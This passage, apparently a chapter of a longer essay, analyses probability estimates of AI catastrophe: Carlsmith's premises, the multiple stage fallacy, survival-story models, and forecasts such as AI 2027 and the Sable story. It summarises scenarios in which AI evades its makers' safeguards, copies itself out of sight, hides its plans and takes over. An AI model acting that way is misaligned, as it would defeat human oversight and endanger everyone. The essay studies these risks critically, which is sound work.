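| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
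| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought AI might do $1 trillion of damage without ending human control, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also expected smaller accidents to warn people before AI did damage on that scale. He called his figures subjective and unstable, and gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent for the total probability.

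In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. A product of six numbers can double without a large change in any of them. For example, raising the claim about building safe systems from 40 to 55 percent and the claim about humanity losing power from 40 to 60 percent increases the total from 5.1 to 10.6 percent. The total can also rise over time as some of the claims come true. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, and someone who treats the claims about ability and incentives as settled but keeps the other four numbers gets about 10 percent.

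Carlsmith's list puts most of the burden of proof on the person warning of catastrophe, who has to defend six claims, while a critic can defeat the argument by refuting one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, contrasts this with the approach of Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning that all the conditions must hold for disaster to happen. Soares argued in 2022 that disaster is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it.

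Suppose there are five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 20 percent chance if the others don't happen first. The probability that at least one happens is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Now anyone who promises safety has to defend five claims, and Soares needs only one of them to be false. According to the entry, both models are simplifications, because a real disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

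These layouts can give the same answer. Carlsmith's figures also imply a 35 percent chance that nobody can build the dangerous systems, a 13 percent chance that people can but have no strong incentive to, and a 31 percent chance that safe systems are not much harder to build. There is a 7 percent chance that the systems never do $1 trillion of damage, an 8 percent chance that they do but humanity keeps its power, and a less than 1 percent chance that losing power is not a catastrophe. These add up to about 95 percent. A critic who accepts all these numbers agrees with Carlsmith completely, but anyone who reads the list will want the critic to explain how humanity survives.

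### How a long list lowers the answer

About ten years ago, Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple stage fallacy" to the mistake of splitting an outcome into many steps, giving each too low a chance, and so underestimating the outcome's probability. In a well-known example, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 percent chance at each.

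Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong when steps are multiplied. One problem is that some of the listed steps may not be necessary. Carlsmith accepts that this is true of his own list. Scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to, and systems without all the abilities he describes might still seek power. He therefore regards his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He adds so little because most of his claims are hard to avoid. For example, AI can hardly take power from all of humanity without doing great damage.

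People also fail to update the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a jar contains 100 sweets that are all red, all green or all blue. Each sweet has a 1/3 chance of being blue, and the chance that all of them are blue is also 1/3, because if one is blue, the rest must be too. Someone who multiplied 1/3 by itself 100 times would get almost zero. Trump's stages were somewhat like the sweets, since a candidate who had survived three of them was probably stronger than Silver had thought.

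The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his six claims, and a later analysis checked whether these rose and fell together. Of the 15 pairs of claims, 13 had a positive correlation. For instance, reviewers who thought that safe systems would be hard to build also tended to think that a large accident would grow into a complete loss of human power. The correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same reviewers' answers to the same six questions, so the count of 13 is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would otherwise be.

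A correlation between reviewers doesn't prove that any one of them multiplied badly. Each may have a consistent view of the world that makes all six claims likely or all six unlikely. The pattern matters more to someone who has to decide whom to trust. Suppose Ben trusts two experts equally, and the worried one gives every step of a six-step story 90 percent while the calm one gives every step 30 percent. The whole story has a 53 percent chance if the worried expert is right and a 0.07 percent chance if the calm one is, so Ben should say about 27 percent. If he averages their figures at each step instead, he gets 60 percent six times over, and

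0.6⁶ = 0.047

or less than 5 percent. He has forgotten that he would learn something about the experts along the way. After five of the steps had happened, he would have good reason to trust the worried expert, and should give the last step about 90 percent.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who gives each of 24 steps a 95 percent chance may feel generous, but the product is only 29 percent. If the outcome really has a 90 percent chance, the steps need to average about 99.6 percent each, and it feels reckless to be that sure of anything in the future. An opponent can exploit this reluctance by adding steps to make an outcome look unlikely.

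These are mistakes in choosing the steps and the numbers. The chain rule is valid, so anyone who has listed the right steps and updated each probability properly will get the right answer, however long the list is. Carlsmith adds that using very few premises, or just guessing the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true. If Anna gives a single probability that the bacterium will ruin a water supply, Ben can't tell whether she has considered the cold groundwater. Even if one method may be biased, another isn't necessarily less biased. To try to limit the problem, Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer premises, restated it again in terms of humanity being fine instead of doomed, and made his numbers consistent across the versions.

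Critics often say that multiplying the steps usually gives low answers, but showing this would require a record of forecasts made both with and without splitting the question into steps, and the critics have not produced one. Some good forecasters split questions this way because they have found that people overestimate how easily one event leads to the next, as the analysts in Istanbul seem to have done with Poland.

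### Ten steps to AI that can do almost any job

The most extreme result of this method came from a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. The judges wanted to know the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their own estimates ranged from 10 to 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated 0.4 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI for the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI.

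They listed ten steps and gave each a probability. Researchers must invent the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), and running the AI must cost less than $25 for work that takes a person an hour (16%). Companies must build good, cheap robots (60%) and produce enough chips and electricity (46%). The project must also avoid delays from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%).

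Anticipating criticism, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds," and invited readers to substitute their own probabilities. They argued that their steps were general enough to cover the different routes to such AI. They also said that they had adjusted their estimates for later steps on the assumption that earlier ones had happened, which sometimes raised their total. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. Other adjustments lowered the total, because they thought that once thinking machines appeared, governments would be more likely to regulate AI and countries more likely to go to war.

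Their estimate of 46 percent for chips and electricity shows how hard such updating is. They weren't sure whether AI would need 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion, and said that manufacturing would be easy in the first case and nearly impossible in the second. But this step already assumes that AI costs less than $25 an hour to run, which is much more likely if it doesn't need many chips. They raised the estimate because of the earlier steps, but nobody can check whether they raised it enough.

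The list also has so many steps that even if the hardest ones, about algorithms, learning and cost, were all certain, the other seven would limit the total probability to about 10 percent. The five possible delays alone reduce the total by more than 60 percent.

AI has since progressed much faster on the technical steps than these numbers imply. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that no one knew how to invent the algorithms. By December 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) found that an OpenAI model could solve research calculations in physics at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical one might take a world expert up to a day. That is far below $25 an hour, although a well-defined calculation is much easier to hand over to AI than most jobs.

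The forecast may still prove correct, since transformative AGI by 2043 would also require robots, factories and 17 more years without a serious interruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected "stunning advancements" that would fall short of their definition of transformative AGI. But someone who gave the cost step a 16 percent probability in 2023 should now give it a considerably higher one, and should consider whether the other figures were too low for the same reason.

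Even if they were right, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2043 could still be 1 percent or higher. They acknowledge that an AI able to design a deadly virus would have to do so only once, so its running costs and its ability to do other jobs would not matter. AI would need cheap robots to replace most workers, but some disasters would not require them.

### Five chances to avoid disaster

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the probability of extinction or permanent loss of power from misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, at 2.6 percent. The Bulldog listed five things that could prevent it and estimated how likely each was if the others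 had failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals (70 percent).
- Researchers find better methods that do so (70 percent).
- AI attempts something terrible and fails, and people shut it down (60 percent).
- AI is unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

Disaster requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

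The Bulldog still thought this was an appalling risk, greater than the risk of dying in a car crash, and wanted the world to do much more about it. The Bulldog disagreed with the book over the burden of proof for believing in disaster, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought was close to certain.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms accused the Bulldog of every part of the multiple stage fallacy. The Bulldog had anticipated this charge, writing in the review that people can also err by multiplying too little and that each figure explicitly assumes the other protections have failed. Harms replied that stating this assumption is easier than applying it. The Bulldog expected better methods to work partly because developers could train AI in many different situations and read the notes it writes while reasoning, but if ordinary training has already failed, many of these ideas have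 failed too. Harms thought it would be more natural to treat ordinary training and better methods as one protection. The Bulldog's figures imply that this combined protection has a 91 percent chance of working, which looks like a much bolder claim than 70 percent for each.

For the near miss to save humanity, AI must be powerful enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch, and the scare must persuade enough of them to stop it in time. Harms pointed out that several things have to go right here and quoted the Bulldog's own arithmetic, by which five steps with an 80 percent chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. This objection is fair, but it makes the rescue look unlikely by splitting it into steps, which is the method Harms criticises when it is applied to the disaster.

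Harms also shows how to produce a high estimate of doom with a long list. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think that a 99 percent chance of surviving it sounds reasonable. Over 100 years this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone. The person has never considered whether the danger would last that long, or whether a society that had lived with superintelligence for 67 years would have learned to do so safely.

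The list of protections may also leave out some disasters. An AI with acceptable goals could still help a malicious person build a weapon. The Bulldog had considered such misuse separately and thought it more likely than misalignment, at about 8 percent, so the 2.6 percent figure did not cover every danger from AI. Harms adds that people might lose power gradually as AI outcompetes them.

Part of the disagreement disappears once both sides assess the same claim. The book's title is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. The Bulldog's list also includes the chance that nobody does and the chance that people stop after a scare, which Harms treats mainly as reasons to demand a ban, not as evidence that the technology is safe. Without those two chances, the Bulldog's other figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. That is still far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and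 Soares, but it is nearly three times the number that readers of the review are likely to remember.

### Four ways to survive

The Bulldog used a list of protections to argue that disaster was unlikely. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a similar list to argue that people who doubt the danger have more to prove. They begin with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe two main ways each could be.

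The science might be too hard for AI ever to become extremely powerful, which they call a technical plateau. They doubt this because spending more on computing has improved AI predictably, and AI might soon speed up its own improvement. Even without superintelligence, millions of AIs as capable as people could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and its weapons.

A cultural plateau would occur if humanity banned AI research. Governments do not agree that AI threatens human survival, the rewards for continuing are large, and a country that stops alone leaves its rivals to carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than calm reflection to produce a ban, just as nuclear accidents turned people against new reactors. But the ban would have to last for the thousands of years they have in mind, and none of their historical examples has lasted nearly that long.

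If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity. Alignment, in this sense, doesn't require AI to be good, only to have no reason to get rid of people. One objection is that AI and people will compete for resources and control. Another is that if one AI were harmless because it had no interest in human affairs, companies would go on to build a more useful one.

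The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them. Here too, survival becomes less likely over the centuries, because every safety technique depends on something that can fail, such as a human inspector or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. Safety research may also fall behind at times as AI gains new abilities, and one such period might be enough for a catastrophe.

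Cappelen and colleagues say that describing survival in this way "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics to explain how humanity will survive." People tend to dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, and the philosophers want them to notice that stories of survival are too.

For the calculation, they compare the four protections to slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. A danger gets through only if it finds a hole in every slice. They also describe a game in which humanity tosses up to four biased coins and survives if any of them lands heads. Each protection has a probability of working on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. If s is this probability and is the same for all four, the chance of destruction is

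(1 − s)⁴

| Chance that each protection works | Chance of destruction | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 10% | 65.61% | 34.39% |

The probabilities don't have to be equal. Someone who assigns a 10 percent chance to the technical plateau, 20 percent to a ban, 50 percent to alignment and 40 percent to oversight gets a 21.6 percent chance of destruction. For a pessimist whose figures are all between 5 and 25 percent, the preprint gives a range of roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be about 32 percent (0.75⁴).

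The preprint also overstates how much the optimist and the pessimist disagree about survival. It says that the optimist, who gives each protection a 90 percent chance of working, considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, who gives each 10 percent. That figure is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction, which are 65.61 percent for the pessimist and 0.01 percent for the optimist. The optimist considers survival only about 2.9 times as likely as the pessimist does.

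### Whether the burden moves

In this model, disaster requires all four protections to fail, so an optimist has the same advantage that Carlsmith's critics had. In the middle row of the table, the optimist gives each protection an even chance of working and can't say which one will save humanity, but is still almost 94 percent confident of survival. Cappelen and colleagues want optimists to answer the challenges "story by story." But an optimist doesn't have to show that any particular story is likely, because survival can be likely overall even if no single story is.

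They calculate how confident optimists must be. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep the chance of destruction below 5 percent. They describe this as quite a strong attitude. But two protections with a 50 percent chance each provide 75 percent between them, and two with 55 percent each provide 80 percent. A person can therefore meet this test without giving any of the four much more than a 50 percent chance.

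To get the risk down to 1 percent, each protection would need about a 68 percent chance of working, and to get it down to 1 in 10,000, each would need a 90 percent chance. The burden of proof therefore depends on how strong a claim the doubter makes. Someone who tells a government that the danger is negligible is claiming to be very confident in several protections and should give reasons, while someone who says only that disaster is less likely than survival is claiming far less. Likewise, people who warn that destruction is nearly certain have to show that all four protections will almost certainly fail.

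In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung draws a more even-handed conclusion from the model than the people who proposed it. He says that neither side may treat its own view as the default, and that both should be confident only if they have strong arguments. Nordmann could say something similar about a forecast of abundance. Dung's standard fits AI better than a rule that one side must always make its case first.

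Dung also points out that omitting a way to survive from a list of survival stories leads to overestimating the danger, while omitting a way to be destroyed from a list of destruction stories leads to underestimating it. For example, a list of survival stories might leave out the possibility that many powerful AIs with different goals would keep one another in check, so that none could take over even though people had lost the ability to oversee them. Dung therefore treats a calculation like Carlsmith's as a lower bound on the danger and the survival calculation as an upper bound, and recommends making both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

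Cappelen and colleagues accept in their reply that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This method works for parties because people have been to many of them. Nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, so there is much less reason to think that a similar list for AI is nearly complete.

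The two calculations are bounds only if the numbers in them are right. Cappelen and colleagues say that conflict between AI and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. Someone who gives oversight a 50 percent chance of working, forgetting that alignment has already failed, will therefore get too low a probability of destruction, which is the multiple stage fallacy again. The bounds also have to cover the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5 percent is for a permanent loss of human power by 2070, while the survival model covers thousands of years and doesn't count the loss of political control as destruction if people keep their freedom in private life.

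Someone who has no idea how likely the protections are can't get around this by assigning 50 percent to each. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, because of how the layers are related, a person who is indifferent between the possibilities should give destruction a higher probability than one might at first suggest. Suppose they consider the five possible endings, four kinds of survival and one of destruction, equally likely. Destruction then has a 20 percent chance, more than three times the 6.25 percent that results from giving each of the four protections a 50 percent chance of failing. Both figures reflect ignorance, and they differ only because the first divides probability evenly among the endings, while the second divides it evenly at each step.

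Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether a single working protection would be enough. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), she uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is one sudden event, such as a deliberately started nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as people put AI into banks, armies, public services and other connected systems, until a shock that those systems could once have survived makes them all collapse.

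Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their cash reserves for decades without trouble, because a bank that runs short borrows from another. No single failure looks serious enough to justify stricter rules, and then one shock spreads through all the banks. If AI weakens society in this way, a technical plateau would not save humanity, because the danger could keep growing after AI had stopped improving. A ban in response to an accident also becomes less likely, since there may be no serious accident until it is too late. She suggests tests like those central banks use to measure how much strain a bank could bear.

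Cappelen and colleagues answer that the long period in their model allows for slow disasters. If fairly weak AI led to human extinction over several hundred years, they would not call it a technical plateau, because the AI had been powerful enough to cause extinction. This keeps the model consistent but makes the plateau harder to establish. Evidence that AI will stop improving is no longer enough, because the AI that exists at that point also has to be safe for thousands of years. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that progress will stall and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that the AI that exists by then would slowly ruin society anyway. The chance that the plateau protects humanity is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent.

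## What detailed AI catastrophe stories establish

Carlsmith's six claims and the four ways to survive each fit in a small table, but most people hear about the danger as a long story with companies, dates and characters. Two such stories appeared in 2025. *AI 2027* presented its story as a forecast, so readers can compare it with events. Yudkowsky and Soares told a story about an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but only to illustrate an argument they make elsewhere in the book. They therefore have less to prove about their plot than a forecaster does, and they would earn less credit if some of it came true.

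### A forecast with dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy." They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research, and each generation helps build the next. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. The company isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues and AI takes over the world. By 2035 data centres and laboratories cover the Earth, and little remains of humanity except a store of genomes and brain scans and tame, human-like creatures that approve of everything the AI does.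 The team also wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argued that AI 2027 used narrative technique where it should have used forecasting. The graphs and citations make the story look like science, he wrote, but it changes the subject at the crucial moments. For example, it barely explains how OpenBrain builds Agent-3, and instead describes the president hearing about it in a briefing. Marcus has a point, because finding the president's worries believable gives a reader no evidence about whether anyone can build Agent-3.

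Marcus then tried to show how improbable the story was. He supposed that it needed eight breakthroughs, gave each a 5 percent chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent:

0.05⁸ = 0.00000000004

Marcus concluded that the chance of AI replacing humanity within a decade was "indistinguishable from zero." This is an extreme form of the multiple stage fallacy. A company that had just built Agent-3 would have a much better than 5 percent chance of building Agent-4, since Agent-3 would be helping. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the total would be 17 percent. Marcus also treats a delayed step as if it would never happen. He says himself that if good research agents don't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after them moves back, but a delay from 2027 to 2031 would not prevent the disaster.

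The story came with research supplements, including a model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Part of the model used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a human expert would need. The modellers started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and gave roughly 40 percent of the weight to a curve on which it first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. On that curve, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

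4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, wherever it starts. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for superhuman programmers was still in 2026.

A computational physicist who examined the model in detail also objected that it treated the 10 percent figure as certain and that the written description misrepresented parts of the code. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, checked this critique for factual errors before it was published. He agreed with some of it, withdrew one of the arguments for the curve, and allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent figure in a new version of the model.

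Some readers defended the forecast despite these flaws. They argued that everyone has to plan for some future, and that people who ignore a poor model usually fall back on an unstated assumption that little will change. A person who saves a little less or changes jobs because of a mistaken forecast may not lose much. This is a reasonable argument about how much evidence action requires, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to believe the forecast, because a curve that gives nearly the same answer for any starting point provides almost no evidence about the date.

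### Why the likeliest story is too fast

The timeline in *AI 2027* would probably have been too fast even if every part of the model had been sound. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives the view of one researcher at the institute, explains that the team asked at each point what was most likely to happen next. People who plan a building project this way finish late because they leave out delays that are each unlikely, such as a strike, a flood or a missing permit, even though some delay of this kind usually happens.

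Suppose a story has 12 stages, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking two months and a 40 percent chance of taking eight. A writer who always picks the more likely length will tell a story that lasts 24 months. That is the most likely single sequence of events, but its probability is only about 0.2 percent (0.6¹²). In the median case, five stages are slow and the story lasts 54 months.

In the story the MIRI researcher considered most likely, AI takes control around 2028, but the researcher's median estimate was about 2030 or 2031. Adding a war or a trade crisis to *AI 2027* would have made it more realistic because strange things do happen, but also less realistic because that particular crisis probably wouldn't. The researcher predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished *AI 2027* had warned readers more prominently.

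Kokotajlo later told a reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the organisation that published *AI 2027*, that his own median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. A different title might have avoided some of the confusion.

### How the first predictions turned out

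The AI 2027 team had tried to make its predictions easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first months with what had happened. They scored the pace of each measurable prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Overall, events had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

AI fell furthest short of the scenario in software. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion. Its value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the original model in which superhuman programmers arrived in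 March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combined these results. The AI Futures Project averaged them by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent. Any single number requires a choice like this, and here the forecasters chose how to grade their own predictions, but readers can check each prediction in a public spreadsheet.

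Most of the predictions without numbers also held up. As predicted, companies advertised AI assistants that could book a trip or place an order, and few people used them, while programmers began to rely on agents that could work alone. The story was wrong about how close the race between companies would be. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders thought the best American companies were within two months of one another. They also admitted that the prediction that a company would write a document of rules for its AI to follow was easy, because companies were already doing this when *AI 2027* came out.

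During 2025 the forecasters decided that AI would take longer than they had thought. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because time horizons were doubling roughly every four months instead of every five and a half. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

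| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland put a 10 percent chance on a date before June 2027 and 10 percent on one after October 2070. The same update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), raised the estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*.

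METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expected that, unless companies deliberately slowed down, an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027.

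They also said that their model had been wrong. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 percent. The new forecast relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Since one report moved the forecast this far, the next could easily move it back.

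*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts when the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94 percent in September. Even *AI 2027* underestimated how much money AI companies would make. In its scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

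Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had the same experience in less than two months. In January she predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours, at a 50% success rate, by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

These results show that a modest forecast is not always the safe one, since the superforecasters' cautious numbers were further from the truth than those in a scenario written like a thriller. But 18 months of surprisingly fast progress will make anyone who predicted speed look accurate, whatever their reasons. If progress had stalled in 2025, Todd might have found that the superforecasters did best.

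Marcus also predicted that agents like Agent-1 would stay in a "just a demo" phase for years, but by February 2026 customers were paying for Anthropic's programming agent at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. He was more accurate in doubting that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. The graders found that it helped a lot with programming but less with other parts of the work.

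### From the first chapters to the last

Even if the early chapters of *AI 2027* prove accurate, that gives little reason to expect its ending to be accurate. Those chapters describe better software and higher revenue, which would also appear in a story where everything goes well.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 someone gave a 50 percent chance to AI progress stalling, 30 percent to fast progress that people keep under control, and 20 percent to fast progress that ends in catastrophe. They then see two years of rapid improvement, which had a 10 percent chance if progress was going to stall and an 80 percent chance in each of the other two cases.

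| | Before | Chance of the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| Fast and under control | 30% | 80% | 53% |
| Fast and catastrophic | 20% | 80% | 36% |

The early successes raise the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 36 percent by making a stall less likely. Control is still one and a half times as likely as catastrophe, as it was before the evidence. Someone who had always expected fast progress and disagreed with *AI 2027* only about the ending would have no reason to change their mind.

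The example assumes that speed is harmless. If fast progress leaves companies too little time to test their systems, it should count somewhat more in favour of the catastrophe. The team's success is also some evidence of good judgement, but its record so far mostly tests skill at extrapolating revenue, which is different from skill at predicting an AI's goals.

Some predictions do concern control, and they are better evidence about the ending. The forecasting company FutureSearch had contributed the most cautious estimates to the original project, and its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, in *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they saw an "unnerving number of parallels" with events. In the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious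 security flaws, and that this ability had come from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic kept the model from the public, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, though it gave access to about 40 organisations.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this to the American defence secretary calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The themes are similar, but nobody who read the scenario in 2025 would have predicted the second event from the first. FutureSearch acknowledges that it is hard to evaluate a story for accuracy. As with science fiction, anyone who looks for matches afterwards will find some. FutureSearch moved its own forecast for superhuman programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

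### Sable and the routes not taken

Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect events to unfold exactly as they do in their story about Sable, a new AI that is better than people at many kinds of thinking. Sable evades its makers' safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It then causes a pandemic and makes itself far more intelligent. It invents microscopic factories, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space, and nobody survives.

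Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice of story on a page of the book's website called *Why did you pick this setup?* They write that every detail about the future is an opportunity to be wrong, and that they can no more list the coming breakthroughs in order than predict the weather on a particular day next month. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and they chose Sable's route arbitrarily from among many. They compare the outcome to an easy prediction, where almost every path leads to the same place even though nobody can say which path people will take.

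Yudkowsky and Soares also call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the truth will be. An accurate prediction can be hard to believe. Someone in 1925 would have found an accurate description of social media and widespread obesity harder to believe than a simpler, false story about the future. Yudkowsky and Soares left out strange details so that readers could follow the argument. A reader who finds Sable's story convincing should therefore not count that reaction as evidence, since they designed the story to produce it.

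The story can't support the book's thesis that almost all paths end the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would be even more convincing. They sketch three other beginnings, including one in which AI progress stalls for years and then resumes, and one in which AI gradually grows more powerful without any breakthrough. These show that the argument doesn't depend on a particular invention. But even a hundred such stories would not be a fair sample of possible futures if they were all written by people who expect disaster.

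The routes also share some of their steps. Suppose a hostile AI has a hundred ways to defeat humanity, and at least one of them is practically certain to work. If there is a 30 percent chance that the AI will be hostile, the probability of disaster is still only 30 percent, and another hundred routes won't raise it. If every route also requires the AI to hide its plans, and its makers have an 80 percent chance of discovering them in time, the probability drops to 6 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need strong reasons for the steps the routes share. They agree that the arguments in the first part of the book, not the details of the story, "ultimately carry the case."

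In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) examined how Sable's success depends on what other people do. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, no meaningful AI laws exist, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus thought people would probably be much more alert by the time AI was that capable.

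According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so the story can now be roughly compared with events. Anthropic had tested Mythos for dangerous behaviour and restricted access to it months earlier, and METR was studying the company from outside. On this point, events so far support Kraus. Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the careless company from their story, as Anna could drop the name of the city, but the plot needs the people around Sable to be inattentive, so they would then have to explain how Sable deceives a careful company.

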